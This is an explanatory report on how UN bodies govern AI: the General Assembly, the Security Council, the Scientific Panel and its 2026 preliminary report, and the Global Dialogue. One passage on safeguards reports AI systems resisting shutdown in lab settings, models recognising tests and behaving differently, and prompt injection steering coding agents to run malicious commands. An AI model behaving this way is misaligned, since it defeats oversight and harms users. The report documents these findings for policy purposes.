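# The United Nations and AI governance: rules, capacity-building, crisis communication and the role of regional bodies

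## Which UN bodies deal with AI, and what can each decide?

The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945, is an organisation of 193 states. Its members use it to manage threats to peace, negotiate treaties and cooperate on economic, social and humanitarian problems. In recent years they have also used it to discuss AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions through which people steer the development and use of AI systems. Most AI governance happens within states, whose regulators can fine a company or take its product off the market. The UN has no such powers, but it has a forum to which nearly every government already belongs, a permanent staff and several technical agencies.

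No single UN body has charge of AI. Several handle parts of it, and news reports can blur what each can do. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to an AFP story published by The Express Tribune as *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A Secretary-General can propose a framework, but governments have to negotiate it, and whether it binds anyone depends on how they choose to adopt it.

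### The powers of each organ

The United Nations Charter, the founding treaty, divides the work among several organs. All member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, which may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations to governments. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, as do budget decisions. A simple majority settles most other questions, and nobody has a veto. Recommendations can guide conduct but create no legal duty, even for the states that voted for them, so the Assembly's resolutions on AI are known as soft law.

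The Assembly can make binding decisions about the organisation itself. It approves the budget, divides the cost among the members and can create subsidiary bodies. In 2025, without needing any state to ratify a treaty, it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts who assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), an annual meeting.

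The Security Council can make binding decisions on peace and security, which all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Procedural decisions need nine votes. All other decisions also need nine votes, but any permanent member can veto them by voting against. In practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on sanctions or the use of force.

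The Security Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can require states to cut economic relations or communications or, as a last resort, authorise military action. The Charter does not list what counts as a threat, so a sufficiently dangerous AI project or an AI-driven attack could in principle qualify. The obstacle is political, because the companies that build the most capable models are mostly American, their closest rivals are Chinese, and both countries hold a veto.

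The Secretariat is the UN's staff, under a Secretary-General whom the Assembly appoints on the Council's recommendation. Its officials may not take instructions from any government. The Secretary-General can bring any matter that may threaten peace to the Council's attention, convene experts, commission reports and make proposals. These powers are weaker than a vote, but they have mattered for AI. The Assembly's AI resolutions all came from states, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that UN officials were very active in putting the subject on the agenda.

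Specialised agencies are separate organisations with their own founding agreements and member states, and the UN can coordinate them only by consultation and recommendation. The two that matter most for AI are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. The ITU runs the yearly AI for Good summit and develops technical standards. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but companies often follow them because their products have to work with those of other companies. UNESCO produced a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, which Natorski describes as the first universal instrument on regulating AI. UNESCO recommendations are not binding.

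States can also bind themselves by treaty. UN bodies may draft the text and host the negotiations, but the treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

### Multilateral and multistakeholder meetings

In a multilateral meeting, only governments take part and make decisions. A multistakeholder meeting also includes companies, researchers and civil society, though they do not always have a vote. The UN usually runs the two in sequence, with outside groups commenting before governments negotiate, but diplomats sometimes argue as if they were rival systems.

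Natorski concludes from a consistent set of cases up to mid-2025 that states keep the decisive role at every stage, from setting the agenda to carrying out the result. An expert group wrote the preliminary draft of UNESCO's Recommendation, but member states negotiated the final text among themselves, against strong opposition from Russia, Iran and others who wanted regulation left to individual states. For the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, diplomats held eight thematic sessions with industry and other outside experts, including one on AI, but kept the formal negotiation in a separate, government-only stream. The G77, a large coalition of developing countries, and China insisted that the process be "States-led".

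### How AI reached the agenda

Two speeches in the Assembly's annual general debate mentioned AI in 2017, compared with about 39 in 2023. Guterres set up a panel on digital cooperation in 2018 and proposed a digital compact in 2021, according to the timeline on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Who we are* page. In October 2023 he convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members came from government, business, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity.

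The United States led the drafting of the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The draft had 55 sponsors, not including China, when it was tabled on 11 March 2024. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March, by which time China and 122 other countries had joined as co-sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

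The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI uses mild language. It "encourages" states to develop rules for safe AI, test systems for risks before deployment and let users and third parties report incidents. The firmest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Much of the rest concerns help for developing countries. UN News called the resolution a landmark (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). A legal note published for the American Society of International Law, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), gives a more restrained and more useful assessment: the resolution sets goals and principles, but creates no rules and starts no treaty process. The resolution was new in the breadth of its support and in linking AI to development.

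China sponsored a companion resolution on capacity-building, 78/311, which the United States supported and the Assembly also adopted without a vote in July 2024. Supportive states then formed an informal "group of friends" for each resolution. The United States and Morocco lead one with about 70 countries, and China and Zambia lead the other with about 80. Natorski sees in these groups a tendency for richer and poorer countries to divide, which was hidden when both resolutions were adopted by consensus.

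Resolution 78/265, the Panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a separate Assembly resolution on military AI.

### The advisory body's report and its count of 118

The advisory body finished its work in September 2024 with the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Its members found no shortage of principles and declarations on AI, and a severe shortage of countries taking part in them. To show this they took seven initiatives from outside the UN:

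- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, seven rich democracies (2023)
- the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024)

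Of the UN's 193 member states, seven were party to all of these and 118 were party to none. The 118 were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of the 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

The figure of seven is partly an artefact, because only G7 members could join the G7 statement and so no other country could have taken part in all seven initiatives. This does not affect the figure of 118, since the G7 countries also belong to the other six initiatives and would have counted as participants anyway. However, the count excludes UN texts, and it does not treat a country as involved merely because it belongs to the European Union or the African Union. The 118 governments were therefore absent from forums that richer countries mostly started, which is a real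 gap, but this does not mean they had no say on AI anywhere. The figure is also more than two years old, and a fresh sample might well give a lower one, as over 60 countries endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

### What became of the recommendations

On 22 September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad resolution on reforming international cooperation. Like any Assembly recommendation, the Compact is not legally binding. In it, states committed to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, and asked the Secretary-General for proposals on funding and staffing. Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the Panel and the Dialogue, set out the details of the two bodies. The Assembly adopted it without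 a vote on 26 August 2025.

The advisory body had made seven recommendations, and they fared differently.

1. An international scientific panel. Governments adopted this with a tighter brief. The advisory body wanted an annual report, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports whenever new risks emerged. Under resolution 79/325 the Panel writes one annual "non-prescriptive" report, with thematic briefs as it deems necessary.

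2. A policy dialogue twice a year. Governments adopted it as a yearly meeting of up to two days. The advisory body also wanted states to use it to share, voluntarily, AI incidents that had strained or overwhelmed their own agencies. Incidents are missing from the seven topics in the resolution, although the list is not exhaustive.

3. An AI standards exchange, with a register of definitions and standards. Governments did not create this body. In the Compact they called on the existing standards organisations to work together. The underlying problem is considerable: ITU and three standards organisations outside the UN had 117 AI standards between them by June 2024, up from three in 2018, with no agreed definition of "fairness" or "safety".

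4. A capacity development network, to link training centres and share computing power and data. This went ahead in some form. In February 2026 Guterres welcomed the response of member states to a call for a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, in a speech published by the United Nations.

5. A global fund for AI. In the Compact governments asked only for a report on voluntary financing, which the United Nations issued in July 2025. Guterres then announced consultations on a fund, in remarks to governments that the United Nations published, and in February 2026 was still calling for one, with a target of $3 billion.

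6. A global framework for AI training data. Governments dropped the AI-specific version. The Compact led instead to a working group on data governance in general, under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

7. A small AI office in the Secretariat. Governments broadened it. The Assembly decided on 24 December 2024 to turn the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy into an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, as CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* recounts. The new office dates its existence from 1 January 2025, and AI is one subject among several in its mandate.

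Governments readily accepted bodies that study and discuss AI, but changed or postponed the proposals that needed money or would have set common terms for standards and data. The advisory body had stopped short of recommending an international AI agency, citing the practical difficulty of building large institutions, though its members thought more serious risks could change that judgement.

### What counts as a regional organisation

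The UN Charter allows for "regional arrangements or agencies" that deal with peace and security, without defining them. They may settle local disputes, but they need the Security Council's authorisation to take enforcement action. In practice, a regional organisation in AI governance is a body of states from one part of the world, such as the European Union, the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The OECD, the G7 and the G20 are not regional because their members qualify by economic standing. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, is harder to classify. Its 46 members are European, but the United States, Japan, Peru and others helped draft its AI convention, which states from any region may join.

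UN platforms that deal with AI or with closely related security questions, as of December 2026:

| Platform | Function | Members | Output | Does the output bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Rules, capacity | 193 states, one vote each | Resolutions, including the Global Digital Compact | No, except on the UN's own budget and bodies |
| Security Council | Crisis | 15 states, five with a veto | Decisions, recommendations | Decisions bind all UN members |
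| Secretary-General and Secretariat | Rules, capacity, crisis | International officials | Proposals, reports, warnings to the Council | No |
| The Panel | Evidence for rules and capacity | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Annual report, thematic briefs | No |
| The Dialogue | Rules, capacity | All governments, with other stakeholders taking part | Co-Chairs' summary | No |
| The Global Mechanism (permanent forum on the security of information and communications technology) | Crisis, rules | All UN member states | Reports by consensus | No |
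| ITU | Rules, capacity | Member states, with companies and universities in the technical work | Technical standards, training | Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| UNESCO | Rules, capacity | Member states | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, readiness assessments | No |
| Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building | Capacity | Participating states | Exchange and cooperation | No |

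## What do the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI do?

The Panel assesses evidence about AI, while the Dialogue is a forum where governments and other groups discuss AI governance. Resolution 79/325 set up both, and neither can make rules. Their main products so far are the Panel's preliminary report and the Dialogue's two-day meeting, both from July 2026.

### What resolution 79/325 provides

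The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The UN General Assembly gave it no power to test AI models or demand data from the companies that build them. The Panel's 40 members present their annual report at the Dialogue. Their two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, also update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

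UN General Assembly negotiators broadened the exclusion of military AI from the Panel's and the Dialogue's work as they revised the draft resolution. In the second revision, the term "non-military domain" appeared only in the description of the Global Digital Compact. In the fourth, dated 17 July 2025, negotiators extended the limit to the resolution itself and to all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and it stayed in the final text. The limit is in the preamble, which governments usually use for background rather than instructions, but the Panel treats it as binding. Its members left autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse of AI out of their first report. Military and non-military AI are hard to separate in practice, since armies and criminal gangs can use the same model to find flaws in software.

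The Secretary-General recommends the panel's members after an open call with published criteria, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Governments can nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General only has to give their nominees "due consideration". No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after appointment. Governments did not settle who checks these disclosures, whether the public may read them, or when members must recuse themselves from a subject.

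Governments also gave the Panel no rules of procedure. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke attributes this to political expediency, saying that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the G77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some influence over the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, and they seem to have got most of what they wanted. On the day of the adoption, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the bloc, said it had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

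The Secretary-General has to support both bodies "within existing resources", which means without new money from the UN's regular budget. The resolution also invites voluntary contributions, on condition that they are public. The Panel's secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, and wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without their contributions.

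According to Oweke, governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat because UN entities compete for mandates and donors. They preferred to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which includes many UN entities. The Office still coordinates the secretariat, but as a safeguard, the staff who help with drafting report to the Panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administration.

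### Choosing the 40 members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, from the news aggregator Particle. The 40 people on the Secretary-General's list come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Oweke counts four who work mainly for a large American technology company. The members later elected two Co-Chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

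The Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, but the United States demanded one on the appointments. The Assembly approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

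Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the member Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one member without withholding support from the other 39.

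The United Kingdom voted in favour, and its representative urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

### How the preliminary report handles evidence

The United Nations (2026) released the Panel's *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. The Panel's members first met in March and wrote the report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They left it until after publication to consult more widely with outside experts. The report covers seven domains: the science of AI; its uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance.

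The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) organises its approach around what its members call an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early have little evidence to go on, but if they wait for proof they may miss the chance to act. The panel responds by describing what researchers know now, listing what they do not know, and updating both as the field changes. This does not resolve the dilemma, and perhaps nobody could.

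The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and add that none of them is expected to endorse every point. They give no scale of confidence, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's body for assessing climate science, attaches terms such as "high confidence" to individual findings. Without such terms, readers of the AI report cannot tell a claim that all 40 members accept from one that a third of them doubt.

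On some subjects the members are open about their ignorance. They write that they cannot draw confident conclusions on:

- whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- how AI will change employment
- how far AI helps people outside governments to make chemical or biological weapons
- how well existing governance instruments work
- how people's individual dealings with AI add up to effects on society

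Parts of the report are less careful, though. In the executive summary, the members write that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, and name no country. In the chapter on the economy, the same finding is about the United States and starts from 1940. The members also write that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", citing the UN's trade and development agency. The number matches the advisory body's 2024 count, which covered seven initiatives outside the UN. By July 2026, all 118 had a seat at the Dialogue. Neither slip affects the main conclusions, but a slower review would probably have caught both.

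### Findings on capabilities, safeguards and compute

AI capabilities have improved quickly, and the pace may be increasing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also cites research in which the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. These figures run only to spring 2026, and models have improved a good deal since.

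The members are most worried about safeguards. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The tests themselves are becoming less reliable, for several reasons:

- Models may have memorised the answers during training.
- Many tests are now too easy to separate a very capable model from a better one.
- Some models can recognise that they are in a test and behave differently.
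- Testing one AI agent (a system that acts on its own using software tools) does not reveal what happens when many of them interact.

In laboratory settings, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members conclude that there are no reliable methods yet for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. They also report that attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

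The report's longest case study is about cyber security. In April 2026, developers gave a small group of organisations early access to models that are unusually good at finding software flaws, so that defenders could start repairs before attackers had similar tools. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The members conclude that private developers now make decisions that affect international security, such as who gets a powerful model first, and that no international framework covers these decisions.

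The third main finding is that AI development is concentrated in a few countries and companies. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. Private companies made 91% of these models. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with one supplier holding at least 80% of the world market at several steps, including the design of AI chips (Nvidia) and the manufacture of the most advanced ones (TSMC). As a result, most governments depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. The members think that access to AI products would not solve this, because these countries would still have little influence over how companies develop the technology.

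The Co-Chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, saying that these would politicise the evidence, but some passages come close. The members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that a global fund for AI "may help", and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and developers. All three are defensible, but it is awkward for a UN body to propose a UN platform while claiming to stand apart from policy.

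The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Before then it plans shorter thematic briefs, starting with the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The brief on effectiveness may be the most useful to governments. The Panel's members counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that people rarely measure whether they work.

### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

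The Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, argues in a statement that the Panel is redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already cover this area. This is not very convincing, as neither agency has a standing group of outside scientists who assess AI as a whole every year. The Panel overlaps much more with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. That series grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. Bengio also chairs that project.

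| | The Panel | International AI Safety Report 2026 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Climate change |
| Authors | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Independent experts under a chair, with government-nominated advisers | Scientists, mostly nominated by governments |
| Who controls the text | The members | The chair and the writers | Scientists, but governments approve the summary line by line |
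| Cycle | One year, plus thematic briefs | About one year | Six to seven years |

The Panel has more international standing than the Safety Report and covers a wider range of subjects. Because 117 governments voted for its membership, a country that had no part in the Bletchley process has less reason to dismiss its findings as other countries' science. Its subjects range from farming and schools to the thousands of languages in which AI performs badly. In Tigrinya, for example, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

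The Panel's report adds less on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It cites the Safety Report for both the evidence dilemma and the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, so agreement between the two reports is weak as independent confirmation. The agreement may still be useful politically. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among policy experts in July 2026, in which participants saw views of AI risk converging across international forums, partly because of these two reports.

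Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, which gives them a stake in the results but takes years. A report on AI that took six years would be too out of date to be useful, so the Panel gave up most of that review to work faster. Its credibility therefore depends heavily on its members' methods and on whether outsiders can inspect those methods.

### Disputes over the Panel's independence

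A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that outsiders cannot yet inspect those methods. They found no account of how the members chose their topics, weighed evidence or settled disagreements, although the United Kingdom had asked for one in February. The Panel named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. The researchers stress that none of this is evidence of improper influence. Dignum does not oppose the idea of the Panel, since she sat on the advisory body that proposed it.

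They also object that the Panel criticises companies for testing their own models and then relies on evidence from those companies. This is partly right, because the cyber security case study rests largely on accounts by Anthropic, which built the model, and Mozilla, which used it. But the figures on general progress come mostly from Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations outside the AI companies. The Panel could address much of the complaint by marking which findings depend on a developer's own account.

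They also charge that the Panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms that existing systems already cause. That seems overstated. The report devotes two of its seven domain chapters to human rights, culture and children, and it documents discrimination, sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report obscures the people behind the technology, but approves of one line, which says that the primary drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions".

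Tucker and colleagues suggest remedies that the Panel could adopt on its own authority, such as publishing its methods and meeting summaries and setting out competing views where experts disagree. They also propose three for member states and the Secretariat to carry out: published declarations of Panel members' interests, pooled funding, and a firewall between the Panel and the UN's digital office. The declarations could follow the model of the European Medicines Agency, which lists its experts' interests in a searchable public database, or the IPCC, which keeps disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Pooled funding is probably the hardest of the three, since few governments have shown any wish to pay.

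### The first Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. Its Co-Chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. IT-Online reported that Tammsaar hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945.

The Co-Chairs spent six months on consultations, some of them regional, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the submissions, while most other groups put safety first.

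Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue, with more than 60 ministers, over 1,000 other organisations and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants, perhaps because the EEAS counted differently. By either count, it was one of the broadest intergovernmental meetings on AI so far. The United States took part at a low level, through a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

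Participants discussed four clusters of topics:

- the opportunities and implications of AI
- the AI divide between countries, including capacity-building
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how different countries' rules can work together
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

The timetable left little time for debate. The Panel had one hour to present its report, and the first two thematic sessions ran at the same time, according to the programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. A delegation of one or two people therefore had to choose between them. National statements began on the first morning, and the Co-Chairs were still working through the list of speakers on the last afternoon, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. If each of the 163 delegations spoke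 for three minutes, the statements would take more than eight hours, a full working day of the two-day meeting.

Governments did not negotiate a text in Geneva. The outcome is a summary that the Co-Chairs wrote themselves, in which they observed four areas of "emerging convergence". UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists them:

1. AI holds promise for sustainable development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity rather than access alone.
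2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
3. Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

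Probably few governments, if any, reject the first three points, but the fourth is mildly contentious because of the American position. None of the four deals with testing models, losing control of them or reporting incidents, even though safety had its own cluster, most groups outside government ranked it first, and the Panel had just presented evidence that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous systems. This is most likely because governments care more about capacity, and because a summary of convergence leaves out whatever they still disagree about. In November, Guterres called for agreed safety measures and a testing regime, which was considerably more than the Dialogue had produced four months earlier.

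### What critics want from a two-day meeting

At the end of July, five coalitions of civil society groups published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed the Dialogue, but found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. Their requests include help with visas, two weeks' notice of session changes and a clearer role for session chairs, all of which organisers could grant before the next meeting at little cost.

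The coalitions' substantive demands go much further. They wanted the Co-Chairs to endorse a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing AI, and to name uses that require a ban or a moratorium, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. Neither idea appears among the four points of convergence. The Co-Chairs had no power to ban anything. They could in principle have recorded that many participants favoured such bans, but presenting a contested demand as common ground would have given governments good reason to distrust the next summary.

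Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, see the lack of authority as the central problem. They argue that researchers and civil society groups have already documented many of the harms under discussion, so they see little need for another place to discuss them. They also criticize the Dialogue and the Panel for rarely naming who is responsible, whether companies that build risky systems or governments that use them for surveillance. They describe the United States as absent, though it did have a slight presence.

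Their call for mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines faces the same obstacle as the coalitions' demands. More practically, they suggest that the Dialogue equip regulators with tools such as procurement standards and templates for disclosure and incident reporting. A government can adopt a procurement standard on its own authority. For a country with few AI specialists, a tested standard or template could be more useful than another declaration, and the Dialogue can circulate one without legal powers.

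The most detailed plan came before the meeting. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed that the Dialogue should work towards a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes. Both work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation. They grouped the annexes under three aims:

- Managing risks: a common framework for testing frontier models, and a declaration on AI and the integrity of information.
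- Distributing rewards: a framework for access to computing power, data and skills, and guidelines for the use of AI in public administration.
- Aligning rules: a mechanism to help national regulations work together, and a paper on options for coordinating the many institutions involved.

The 24-month plan has three phases. Participants would spend six months on scope and the next twelve on expert discussions. Governments would then negotiate a final text and submit it to the General Assembly. Camelli and de Mooij warned against letting the first Dialogue become two days of scripted national statements. They wanted it to settle the Roadmap's structure and leave the drafting for later.

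The Geneva meeting did not do this. The points of convergence mention neither the Roadmap nor its annexes, and national statements took up much of the programme. The plan also describes the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", and counts this as an advantage because delegates can speak candidly, but its last phase is a negotiation. Either the Dialogue would have to start negotiating partway through, or governments would have to negotiate somewhere else. Six annexes are also a lot for a process with no regular budget of its own. A single annex on testing frontier models would be a more realistic start, and would fill the largest gap in the Geneva summary.

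### The second session, New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. For this session, the UN General Assembly also requires the Co-Chairs to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These consultations are the closest either body comes to negotiation. Their result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

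This gives the New York plan a possible route. If its 24 months began in January 2026, when Camelli and de Mooij published it, the final phase would run from July 2027 to January 2028, around the time of the review. Governments could use the consultations to agree on a short list of priorities, and the Assembly could then decide whether to open negotiations on any of them. Common understandings would not be binding, but unlike the Geneva summary, they would be a text that governments had agreed among themselves.

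The future of both bodies also depends on the review, when the Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference. In the resolution, governments decided to hold the Dialogue every year but fixed the arrangements only for 2026 and 2027. This is less restrictive than participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought; they believed the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. The Panel's current members serve until February 2029, so governments will probably judge its value on little more than the preliminary report, a few briefs and the comprehensive report of 2027.

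## Can the UN make rules for AI?

UN bodies can write rules for AI, but apart from Security Council decisions, these rules bind no government until it accepts them. A UN text on AI therefore becomes binding mainly when states ratify it as a treaty, or when a national parliament, regulator or public buyer makes a voluntary text compulsory at home.

### Resolutions, recommendations and standards

A General Assembly resolution is the quickest route, since governments can adopt one within an autumn. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. Governments affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life, and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views.

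Governments acted on the procedural part of the resolution. They sent in their views, the Secretary-General published a report in 2025, and the Assembly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. There is little sign that any army changed its practice because of it. The United States, which has some of the most detailed rules in this area, issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, long before the Assembly took up the subject.

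Member states don't have to follow a UNESCO recommendation, but UNESCO's constitution requires them to submit it to their competent national authorities within a year and to report on what they did about it. Assembly resolutions carry no such duty. In November 2021 UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which covers eleven policy areas. In one of its firmest passages, they agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

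UNESCO's staff then built a readiness assessment, which dozens of governments have used to review their own laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. Chile was the first to finish. Its government then revised the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress in May 2024. This is about the clearest case of the Recommendation influencing legislation, though it was not the only influence, because the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk much as the EU AI Act does. The Recommendation has had far less visible effect on surveillance. China joined in adopting it but kept its surveillance systems. The EU's ban on social scoring is very unlikely to have come from UNESCO, because the European Commission proposed it seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation.

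Engineers from companies, universities and governments draft the ITU's technical standards in study groups. Under a fast procedure, members can approve a purely technical text in about two months if nobody objects. One of the ITU's successes outside AI is X.509, which defines the digital certificates that web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. Practically the whole internet follows this standard, although no treaty requires it. Trade law gives ITU standards some force, because members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards.

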